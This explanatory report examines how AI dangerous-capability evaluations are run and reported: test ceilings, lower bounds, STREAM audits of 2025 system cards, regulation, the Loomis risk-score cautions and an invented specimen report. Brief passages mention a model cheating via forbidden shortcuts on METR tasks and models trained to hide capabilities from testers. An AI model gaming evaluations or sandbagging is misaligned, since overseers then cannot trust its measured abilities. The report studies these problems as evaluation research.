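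The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, since an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the trend across them. ErnestScribbler could not test the case where more skilled people attempted the harder tasks. In that case, the error would grow with task length and could distort the trend too. The reanalysis is one person's work, with code written almost entirely by AI, so it needs checking before anyone relies on the exact figures.

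### Ceilings

A test cannot measure how far a model's ability exceeds the test's hardest tasks. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in 11 of 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12, so their success rates cannot show which model is better.

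GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still differed in time and cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median times of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, with median costs of $429 and $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, and its success rate of zero doesn't show how close it came to succeeding.

A test can still support some conclusions when a model solves nearly all of it. GPT-6 Astra did so on *Think Fast*, an earlier set of tests of what models can do without writing out their reasoning, so *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* could only place its 50% horizon roughly between 8 minutes and 1 hour. The same researchers had previously predicted that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. Even the bottom of the new range is above that, so the results show that the improvement came early, though its size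 is unclear.

### What a success establishes

If a model completes a genuine task without cheating or recalling a leaked answer, and the grader scores it correctly, the result is a lower bound on the model's capability. Engadget reports that AISI describes the Zero Energy results as minimum capabilities.

Because of the misconfiguration, the models could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Their success sets a lower bound on what they can do from inside such a network, but it is not evidence that they could have broken in from outside. Mathur reports that AISI will test both starting points in the next version.

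Help Net Security lists other conditions that made the task easier than a real attack. No security staff watched the network or responded, AISI had turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The lower bound still holds, but these conditions limit the networks to which it applies.

Leaked answers and faulty graders cause more serious errors. A model that recalls a published fix has not shown that it can repair unfamiliar software, and an answer that the grader wrongly accepts is not evidence of skill. METR's figure of 270 hours counts forbidden shortcuts as successes, so it is not a lower bound on the tested model's ability to complete software tasks.

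### When a failure supports a negative claim

A failure is weaker evidence because it has many possible causes besides inability. Its weight depends on how often a capable model would fail the same test. Let P be the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability, and m the chance that a capable model fails. If a model without the capability always fails, then after a failure

probability that the model is capable = P × m/(P × m + 1 − P)

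Suppose that, before testing, there is a 40% probability that a model has a dangerous capability, and that a model without the capability always fails the test. If the test misses the capability in 50% of models that have it, a failure lowers the probability only to 25%. If the test misses it in 5% of them, the probability falls to about 3%. Repeating the test with the same poor tools may hardly help, because the same weakness could cause every failure.

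Developers can reasonably reply that strong elicitation makes m, the probability that testers miss a skill the model has, small. They could test this on models known to have the skill, including some trained to hide it, by counting how often testers who don't know which models these are can elicit it. Success with all of ten such models would still leave a one-sided 95% upper bound of 26% on m. Natural underperformance might also be harder to detect than underperformance produced by training. The developers would also need to show that additional effort had stopped raising the score, and that their testers had better access and tools than the attackers they were worried about.

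A safety margin can absorb some of the remaining error. In an earlier evaluation, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on previous models, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an interval of 75 to 350 minutes. Suppose danger began at a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of work, which is 27 times the upper limit of 350 minutes. If weak elicitation had lowered the measured horizon by a factor of 3, and errors in the human times by a further factor of 2.3, correcting for both would raise the upper limit to about 40 hours, still a quarter of the danger level. An uncertainty as large as the one over GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating would raise the limit to about 140 hours and use up almost all of the margin.

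Margins also shrink as new models appear. According to Newsroom America, the time horizons of leading models have recently doubled about every four months. At that pace, a remaining fourfold margin would last about eight months.

Barnett and Thiergart object that margins depend on warning signs appearing in the right order. Developers often test for an easier precursor skill and assume that a model without it is far from having the dangerous skill. But the gap between the two skills may be small, or one advance in training or elicitation may produce both at once. This objection is strong when developers treat a current model's failure as evidence that a future model is safe. It is weaker when testers can re-examine the same model as better tools appear, as long as the developer can still withdraw it or tighten its safeguards.

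METR had no reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that its abilities were not far beyond those of existing models. Using several sources of evidence helps because different tests are unlikely to share the same fault. But OpenAI supplied the other scores, and a trend cannot rule out a sudden jump. An outside team's results on tasks with the loopholes closed would make the conclusion considerably stronger.

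## Audits of published evaluation reports

Outsiders can check a test for weak elicitation, leaked answers or faulty grading only if evaluators publish how they ran it. Researchers have therefore begun to compare developers' reports against checklists of the details readers need. Medicine has long used such checklists for clinical trials, and the RAGEE checklist covers studies of violence risk tools.

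### What STREAM asks for

STREAM is a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues built it from a checklist that one of them had written for analysing developers' test reports. Three of them expanded the checklist separately, merged their drafts, and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also scored two published reports with a near-final version to see whether their scores would be similar.

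The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What a reader should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test concerns, what scores would rule it in or out, and what a typical question looks like |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions there were, who wrote the answer key and how reliable the grading was |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model the testers used, with which safeguards, prompts and tools |
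| Performance | 3 | The scores, their uncertainty and the results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How people performed on the same test, or why there is no such comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | What the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind and how long its staff had to consider the results |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so no single evaluation has to meet all 28. Each criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a fuller version worth one. Only information in the model report counts, so a developer gets no credit for expert scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

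For uncertainty, STREAM requires at least a standard error or a confidence interval with its level. Full credit also requires the number of runs. Neither requirement specifies which sources of variation the interval must include. In STREAM's model answer, a fictional AI model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5% and a standard deviation of 8.2 points. Ten runs with that standard deviation would produce almost exactly this interval, so it describes performance on one fixed set of questions. A developer could earn full credit with such an interval without reporting how uncertain the model's performance is on similar questions outside the set. NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes between performance on the fixed set and performance on the wider group of similar questions.

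For a human baseline, developers should state how many people took the test, what qualified them, how they scored, and what time, resources and incentives they had. Experts who are rushed or poorly motivated will score too low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. For elicitation, a report must at least list the methods used, and to get full credit it must also give details such as the temperature and the time and token limits.

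For full credit on the falsification criterion, a report must state which results would have led the developer to a different conclusion. It must also state whether the developer registered this interpretation beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. Developers may withhold sensitive details without losing credit if an independent body has seen them and vouches for them in the report.

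### The audit of three reports from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025. For most evaluations, two of the three analysts scored each criterion separately, and all three then met to settle disagreements. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams before finalising them.

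| Report | Evaluation | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented evaluation, part of LAB-Bench | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its two best-documented evaluations | 5 of 19 each |

The auditors scored each of 23 criteria by the best example in any of the reports. On this basis, 16 criteria were at least partly met, including eight that were fully met. No report met any of the other seven, even partly. The auditors single out three of these seven: giving an example question, describing elicitation in full, and stating specific conditions that would have falsified the conclusion.

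The most important omission for a claim about danger is a statement of which results would falsify it. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally and that Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, but readers still could not tell which combination of results would have changed either company's overall judgement. The auditors accept that a developer may prefer to weigh evidence without a fixed formula. They suggest that it publish a set of results that would signal a higher risk than expected, and revise the set if new information emerges.

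All three developers used a version of the VCT but reported it differently. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no human baseline, so readers of the Gemini report could not tell whether its score was high for a virologist. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human baseline but no labelled intervals, so readers could not judge how precise their scores were.

The auditors compared Gemini's six biology and chemistry results with published expert scores. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. However, the VCT comparison favors the model, because the experts had to identify every correct option for each question, while Gemini only had to pick one.

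The answer format also affected the results for o3. OpenAI used the easier format and found no improvement, with both o3 and its predecessor o1 scoring 59%. SecureBio, which co-developed the test, later used the harder format and measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. With about 300 questions answered once each, an unpaired 95% interval for the 9-point gap would run from roughly 1 to 17 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but could be small. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report, but OpenAI could still have warned readers that the easier format might hide progress.

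In its Claude Opus 4 report, Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but included no example questions, so readers can't tell whether the test required recalling facts or planning a procedure. Having so few questions also makes the scores imprecise. For example, a score of 20 out of 33 would have a 95% Wilson interval of 44% to 75%.

All three auditors had helped write STREAM, so the audit does not independently test whether the standard's criteria are the right ones. The developers had published their reports before STREAM existed. The audit did not cover red-teaming or uplift trials. Reed and colleagues thought reporting in general was becoming more detailed.

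### A wider check of benchmark results

An automated system can cover far more results, although it checks them less closely. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) brings together about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks of all kinds. The system checks whether the settings needed to rerun a test are available, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether different sources agree. It shows readers the gaps but does not grade anyone.

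Of the entries for a given model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting, 95.6% lacked the limit on response length, and 93.9% lacked the temperature. For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outside evaluator reported results. On average, the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' records contained none.

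These figures describe database records, which can omit details in the original documents. This affects the documentation finding most. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the fields filled in, but Reuel and colleagues had matching documentation cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark therefore probably lacks a card, and its low score may reflect the system's coverage as much as what the benchmark's designers published.

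Of the pairs of models and benchmarks, 98.2% had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these gaps could be due to chance, because the threshold ignores sampling error. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its scores on two runs will differ by more than 5 percentage points over 40% of the time. Chance would produce such gaps much less often on larger tests, so readers need to know the number of questions to tell a real disagreement from noise.

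### Official guidance and duties

In the United States, guidance on these matters is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments until the end of March 2026 on the draft NIST AI 800-2, which is meant to make benchmark tests more valid, transparent and reproducible. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged NIST to consider research on how reliably AI agents perform.

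NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has also issued a best-practice document. It excludes the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow it closely and still not explain why a score implies low risk. For more depth on testing agents, it refers evaluators to other sources, including AI 800-2.

The European Union's rules have more force. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A developer that follows the EU's code of practice is presumed to comply, but it may show compliance in another way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect in August 2025. The European Commission could begin to enforce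 them a year later by demanding information or access to a model, or by recalling it.

The code requires strong elicitation, whereas STREAM, as a disclosure standard, would give credit for an accurate description of weak elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art methods, guard against deception by the model, and match the abilities of people who might misuse it. Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also recognise that managing risk in general will often require state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out.

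The code's model reports go to the EU's AI Office. A regulator can therefore see details that a developer keeps from the public, but independent researchers can't use those details to check a published claim.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, should require more evidence for claims such as "low risk to critical infrastructure". The proposed rule would apply to any paper that reports a test of certain dangerous capabilities, whatever the result, so researchers could not avoid it by playing down what they found. But a conference has no authority over a system card that a developer publishes on its own website.

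### Results without an argument

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman criticizes the spring 2025 reports for giving many scores without explaining how they support the conclusions. For example, OpenAI reported results from four biology tests and concluded that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, but not there yet. o3's scores approached the ceiling on one test and matched or beat those of human experts on the other three, and OpenAI did not explain why such results put the model below the threshold.

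Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the main bottlenecks to a weapon. The results it shared came from six multiple-choice tests. Anthropic stressed that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, for which it had decided to use stronger safeguards. Stein-Perlman points out that a model less capable than a dangerous one can still be dangerous.

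While testing an earlier model, Anthropic had also declared a version of LAB-Bench saturated and stopped accepting it as evidence that a model lacked dangerous skills. Its Claude 4 report neither repeated nor withdrew this judgement, so someone who read only that report would not have known that the company had discounted the test.

The companies may still have been right, since the later laboratory trial with novices suggests that high scores on written tests can overstate practical help. But they did not have the trial's results in spring 2025, so their reports needed to give whatever reasons they had at the time.

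Tests also often don't specify whose misuse they are meant to represent. A score that is reassuring about misuse by an undergraduate working alone may be irrelevant to misuse by a trained virologist. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that describing the imagined attacker in more detail would expose an evaluation's assumptions and make comparisons between systems more meaningful.

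### The developers' case for withholding detail

Some details in a report could help an attacker, such as which step of a biological procedure a model explains best or which technique gets round its safeguards. Publicity alone could draw attention to a type of attack that few people had considered. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, proposes three levels of disclosure in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*.

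| Audience | Information |
|---|---|
| The public | General methods, models tested, analysis, main findings, limitations and harmless or redacted example tasks |
| Trusted experts and agencies | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results and the techniques used to enhance the model |
| Those responsible for the model's safety | Exploitable weaknesses, training data and private test sets |

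The tiers are flexible. For example, if an evaluation uncovers a serious weakness, even the model's name might stay private until the developer has fixed the problem.

This is a good argument for redacting a laboratory protocol, but it does little to justify leaving out a confidence interval. The forum puts basic statistics in the public tier. It recommends that developers discuss whether a study had enough statistical power and report human performance, since reporting it probably would not increase the risk. It also recommends publishing one example question for each benchmark, with hazardous details removed, but none of the three audited reports included one.

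The conflict over elicitation is harder to resolve. Readers need the details to judge a low score, but an attacker could use them to elicit more capability from the model. Many of the experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted to make the details public, though there was no consensus. The forum suggests that developers could instead publish general principles and the hours spent. Hours are a poor substitute for a description of the method, because a team can spend months on an approach that doesn't work. Readers would learn more from review by an independent body, as STREAM proposes, provided that the body has enough access and expertise to find problems.

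Some experts also told the forum that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability. A mistaken claim may lead to weaker safeguards, and the developer has less to hide if the claim is true. If a model has crossed a threshold, the forum accepts that its developer may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. By this reasoning, Anthropic's judgement that its recent models remain below CB-2 needs fuller public evidence than OpenAI's judgement that GPT-6 Astra is Critical for cybersecurity.

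### Recent system cards and four basic items

The first things to check in any result are the sample size, the confidence interval, the baseline and the decision rule, which is how the result affects the conclusion. Checking OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent claims for these four items is an informal reading, not a STREAM audit by the standard's developers.

GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on browser flaws was 22 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra's. With 40 independent attempts per model, the 95% interval for that gap would run from about 1 to 43 points, and with 400 it would run from about 15 to 29. The interval also depends on how many different flaws were tested.

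Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 depends even more on how precise the measurements are. A modest measured gap is reassuring only if the confidence interval excludes any gap large enough to matter, as in an equivalence test.

Anthropic often uses its own earlier models as a baseline for a new one. In July 2026, it described Claude Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. In September, it reported that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on its internal cybersecurity tests, and it then used Mythos 5.1 as a reference point for Opus 5.5. Such comparisons are easy to run and useful because the same team can test both models in the same way.

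Comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a gradual rise in danger, which McCaslin and colleagues call a "ratcheting" effect. If each of five successive models scores 4 points higher than the last, every increase looks modest, but the total rises by 20 points. An occasional comparison with human experts, or with a fixed level of performance, would reveal the trend. A comparison with an earlier model also can't provide more reassurance than the original judgement about that model, and Anthropic was somewhat uncertain about Mythos 5.1.

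*Decision rule.* In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* attributes this to internal evaluations over the previous few days and expert assessments. By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model met the threshold and that, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

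That describes the capability clearly, but to check the judgement, readers would also need to know which results decided the question between August and September, and which would have kept the model below Critical. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic came closer to stating what would falsify its judgement by pointing to weaknesses it had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. If a later model overcame them, readers would have a specific reason to expect a different conclusion.

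A decision rule can also change from one report to the next. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's system card for that model presented a new description of the company's novel-weapons threshold as a clarification. The old description covered significant help to threat actors in general, while the new one requires a model to substitute for scarce human experts. Anthropic's scaling policy called the change a revision, which is more accurate because a model could meet the first description without meeting the second. Anyone comparing conclusions across reports has to account for this change, whatever the merits of the new threshold.

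Reports can also change after publication. Six days after releasing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, which examine how the model chooses to behave, and recorded the revision in a public change log. An auditor who scored the first version would have missed the addition, so audits should give the date of the version they used.

### Full disclosure of a poor test

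STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can meet the standard even if its evaluations or risk judgements are badly flawed, as long as it includes the information reviewers need to find the flaws.

One of their own examples shows how this could happen. It illustrates a falsification condition with a hypothetical developer that will raise a model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that novices' performance improves by at least 30 percentage points, three times the increase GovAI assumed in its estimate of epidemic risk. An uplift of 25 points would not meet this condition, and an uplift of 40 would not change the rating unless at least two other conditions also held. The example is meant to show clear reporting, not to recommend a threshold, but a developer that adopted and registered the rule could earn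 full credit for stating it.

Disclosure helps people find mistakes. Anthropic published the internet group's average score, the baseline in its trial with Claude Opus 4, so readers could work out that the upper threshold was impossible to reach.

Most of STREAM's criteria apply only to the evaluations a developer chooses to include, so leaving out a test with an awkward result may not lower the score. If developers registered the full list of planned tests beforehand, readers could see which ones were left out.

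Some faults can be found only when someone else runs the test. Even if Anthropic had fully described its elicitation on RE-Bench, readers would not have known that METR could get a much higher score from the same model.

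## Warnings that accompany a result

In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing, but only with written cautions attached. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge received his scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates risk from one to ten on three scales, and Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of extended supervision.

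Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge a secret formula and that a score based on other people's behaviour denied him an individual sentence. The court rejected both arguments because he could check the answers that went into the score and the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

### The five cautions

FindLaw's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* gives the text of the opinion. It requires every pre-sentence report with COMPAS scores to include five cautions:

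- The developer, Northpointe, treats the method as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores rate a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it on a Wisconsin population. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
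- Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections staff with treatment, supervision and parole, not to help judges with sentencing.

The court also ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. But a judge may use a low score to keep someone out of prison, which makes the first rule hard to follow. In ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016), Slobogin points out that, all else being equal, a person with a high score is much less likely to avoid prison or get the minimum sentence.

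*State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, objects that the cautions accompanying a COMPAS score encourage judges to be sceptical of it but give no guidance on how much to discount it. The caution about minority offenders cites no study or figure, although ProPublica had reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants, a finding that Northpointe disputes. A judge who does not know how large the error might be could discount the score too little, or so much that it no longer helps to identify low-risk people.

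The court's warning left out more specific evidence discussed in its opinion. In a 2010 California study, the general COMPAS scale met the conventional standard for such tools, but the violence scale did not. The court could have used that study to caution judges to give the violence score less weight. The caution about group data applies to every statistical tool, so it gives judges no reason to trust one less than another.

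Judges may also be unable to work out how much to discount a score. In a separate opinion, Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The court had also refused Northpointe's offer to submit a brief. She would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, which would at least let an appeal court see how they had used the score.

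The *State v. Loomis* comment adds that a number can influence a decision even when the reader knows the number is weak. Psychologists call this anchoring. People start from whatever figure is available and adjust too little. The comment recommends excluding tools with secret methods, or restricting their use until researchers have tested them further.

### Whether warnings change decisions

The trial judge in Loomis's case had not seen the cautions, so the case does not test their effect. The judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

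Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the Wisconsin warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. Participants decided whether to grant bail in past cases, drawn from a set of fifty, in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. According to Max Planck Law's summary, the warnings changed participants' estimates of risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. The warnings also did not help participants identify the defendants who reoffended. The results were essentially the same when the researchers put the warnings in plain language and added that the machine's predictions were not very accurate.

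A changed estimate does not always justify a changed decision. Someone who refuses bail above a 50% risk would still refuse it if a warning lowered their estimate from 70% to 60%. But with so many participants and cases, some estimates were probably close to the cutoff. The estimates may have changed only slightly, or participants may have based their decisions partly on other grounds.

Stronger warnings did not help. When the researchers combined prominent graphical warnings with feedback and rewards for correct answers, participants followed the machine's advice less often, but they were less likely to follow it when it was closer to the truth. A warning that only lowers trust can therefore make decisions worse.

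These participants were not judges, and they were deciding on bail rather than sentences. *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal Judicature, notes that very little information has been available about how judges use risk assessments in practice. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan found that judges varied widely in their use of the tools and were divided in their attitudes. Neither finding shows whether the Loomis cautions changed anything in Wisconsin.

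Telling judges to treat a score as only one factor may not limit its influence either. Government Technology describes a 2021 study by Green and Chen in which people who saw a tool's predictions gave more weight to the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. The predictions also affected how high they thought that risk was.

Judges can also apply their discretion unevenly. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that judges in Kentucky overrode recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. But in Pennsylvania, staff who screened child neglect reports used their discretion to reduce a racial disparity in an algorithm's recommendations. An instruction to "use judgement" could therefore increase or reduce bias, depending on who follows it.

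#### What readers use instead of the score

A reader who discounts a score must rely more on something else, which may be less accurate. Slobogin discusses an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which people predicted correctly in about 62% of cases and COMPAS, a statistical tool, in 65%. But the participants saw only short descriptions containing a few strong predictors, and they learned after each case whether they had been right, which judges rarely do.

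In the second, Lin and colleagues gave no such feedback, and people did much worse than the tool, even when they knew the base rate. With more detailed case descriptions, they did barely better than chance. These results are a reason to correct a useful score for known errors rather than ignore it. Slobogin also warns that experts who adjust a score often make it less accurate, partly because they count facts, such as criminal history, that the score already includes.

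### Describing a group instead of labelling a person

Slobogin proposes standard wording for experts who use actuarial tools. The expert would name the characteristics that the defendant shares with a group, then state what percentage of that group, given as a range, commits a certain type of offence within a certain period if it does not receive certain interventions.

For Jones, the man in VRAG category 5, an expert might say, "Jones is in the same risk category as 116 people in a Canadian study. The results suggest that 27% to 44% of such people commit a new violent offence within seven years of release." The expert should add that the VRAG's developers counted arrests for simple assault as violence, because a judge might otherwise assume that the percentages refer only to serious attacks. The 27% to 44% range is the ordinary group interval, not the much wider "individual" interval that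 Mossman criticises.

The part about interventions is the hardest to complete. Most of the men in the Zurich study had court-ordered therapy, so their reoffending rate does not show what would happen without treatment. Where researchers have no data on untreated people, the expert should describe the treatment and supervision the group received instead of implying there was none.

Justice Gorsuch's dissent in Diaz suggests an objection to this wording. He saw no difference between testimony that most drug couriers know what they are carrying and testimony that Diaz knew. Some listeners may treat a statement about a group as a statement about the defendant. But the two mean different things and need different evidence, and only the group statement indicates how many people in the group are exceptions.

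#### High, medium and low

Slobogin would bar experts from calling someone's risk "high", "medium" or "low" unless research ties the word to a probability or the expert compares the risk with an identifiable standard. He cites a 2018 article by Scurich, who found that people who communicate risk do not agree on what these words mean. Mossman notes that American courts also disagree about what probability makes someone "likely" to commit sexual violence, although whether the person is confined can depend on this word.

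A label can also hide how often a prediction is wrong. One actuarial tool that Slobogin describes sorts people into six groups, with reoffending rates from 9% to 53%. The top group could reasonably be called "high risk", even though 47% of its members do not reoffend. A judge who hears only the label might guess that the rate is much higher than 53%.

Mossman accepts that many people, including judges and jurors, struggle to use numbers rationally. An expert could give both a label and a number, as long as the label has a fixed meaning. For example, "high risk, meaning that about half of people with this score reoffend within two years" is no harder to understand than "high risk" alone.

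#### Structured judgement without probabilities

Experts who use structured professional judgement usually have no data that would justify a percentage. Slobogin thinks they should avoid probabilities and instead describe the conditions most likely to raise or lower the chance of offending. For example, an expert might say that Jones has been violent mainly when drinking, and that losing his housing would increase the danger.

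This is useful for planning supervision, because the court can see what to change. It is less useful for deciding whether someone's risk exceeds a legal limit. Slobogin's rule stops experts from claiming knowledge they lack, but if the expert gives no level of risk, the judge will have to supply one, perhaps without stating it.

The same approach could improve expert reviews of AI models. Reviewers who can't estimate the probability of misuse could say that the danger would rise if someone stole the model or removed its safeguards. This would be more informative than calling the risk "low", but a developer would still need a standard for deciding whether to release the model.

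### What "cannot rule out" commits a developer to

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. Taken literally, this meant that its evidence left the possibility open, which would have been true whether the probability was 2% or 90%. OpenAI concluded in September that the model had reached Critical, but the opposite conclusion would not have proved the August statement wrong.

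The phrase is also easiest to justify when testing has been weakest. Before any tests, a developer can rule out almost nothing. After ten failed runs, it still cannot rule out a success rate of 20%, but after 100 it can. OpenAI based its announcement on more than a lack of testing, but readers cannot tell from the phrase alone whether a result was worrying or the sample was small.

A developer could describe the same ten failures by saying that it "found no evidence" of the capability, which sounds more reassuring than "cannot rule out" even though the data are the same. "Cannot rule out" suggests that the developer still has to show that the model is safe, while "found no evidence" suggests that someone else has to show that it is dangerous.

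A developer that says it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a capability threshold cannot consistently claim at the same time that the model is below it, or use that claim to justify weaker safeguards. Whether the developer must also take precautions depends on its policy, which may require stronger safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a capability. If the policy has no such requirement, readers learn only that the developer is uncertain.

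A more precise version would specify what remains possible and what evidence would settle the question. For example, a developer could write, "After ten failed runs, we cannot rule out a success rate of up to 26% on this test. We will use the stronger safeguards until further runs bring the upper bound below 5%." Reaching that bound would take 59 runs without a success. The developer could also state its probability that the model has reached the threshold. Outsiders could learn little from one such forecast, but they could use a series of them to check the developer's calibration.

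### A specimen report

The following specimen is this report's own construction. The model, its developer, the test and all the results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can Larch 3 exploit newly published flaws in server software without human help? |
| Model and date | Larch 3, version 3.0.2, with safety filters off; tested 9–20 November 2026 |
| Conditions | Standard security tools, no internet access, one attempt per flaw, up to 40 million tokens per attempt |
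| Sample | 120 flaws, chosen at random from 640 published after the model's training data ended |
| Result | 42 of 120 exploited (35%; 95% interval 27% to 44%) |
| Smaller budgets | 26 exploited (22%) within 10 million tokens; 35 (29%) within 20 million |
| Earlier model | Larch 2, with the same flaws, tools and budget: 24 of 120 (20%; 95% interval 14% to 28%) |
| Human baseline | 12 professional security testers, with ten flaws each and eight hours per flaw: 45% on average (95% interval 35% to 55%) |
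| Decision rule | Registered on 2 November: use stronger safeguards unless the whole 95% interval is below 40% |
| Decision | Use stronger safeguards, because the interval extends to 44% |

The developer chose the flaws at random and Larch 3 tried each one once, so its Wilson interval accounts for differences between flaws as well as chance. The interval applies to the 640 flaws on the list. The human interval is calculated from the 12 testers' individual scores, because ten attempts by the same person are not independent.

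A summary modeled on Slobogin's wording would read, "Without its safety filters, Larch 3 can exploit an estimated 27% to 44% of recently published server flaws of this kind in one attempt of up to 40 million tokens." Unlike the statement about Jones, this summary describes the model's own performance.

The specimen includes five warnings, each aimed at a particular mistake.

| Subject | Warning | Mistake it addresses |
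|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | The last doubling of the token budget added 6 percentage points, and the score was still rising. Treat 35% as a low estimate of the model's best performance. | Treating the limits of the test as the limits of the model |
| Users | Nobody worked with the model. Do not use this result to estimate uplift for novices or experts. | Confusing what the model does alone with what it helps people do |
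| Tasks | The targets were unpatched, and nobody defended them. Expect a lower success rate on defended systems, and do not apply the result to unpublished flaws. | Applying the result to tasks unlike those tested |
| Outcomes | Nobody has compared scores on this test with later attacks. The 35% is not the probability of an attack, and the 40% limit is a judgement. | Treating a success rate as a forecast of harm |
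| Expiry | This result expires on 20 May 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model or another team scores above 44% on the same flaws. | Relying on a result after better evidence is available |

#### Why a general disclaimer fails

If the developer replaced all five warnings with the sentence "These results may not reflect real-world risk, so readers should treat them with caution," two readers could follow that advice and reach opposite conclusions about the model. One might raise the 35% because a larger budget would probably improve it, while the other might lower it because real networks have defenders.

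The specific warnings avoid this problem by showing which claim each correction affects. The elicitation warning is about how well the model could do on these flaws, and the task warning is about how well it would do on other systems, so a reader has no reason to assume that the two corrections cancel out.

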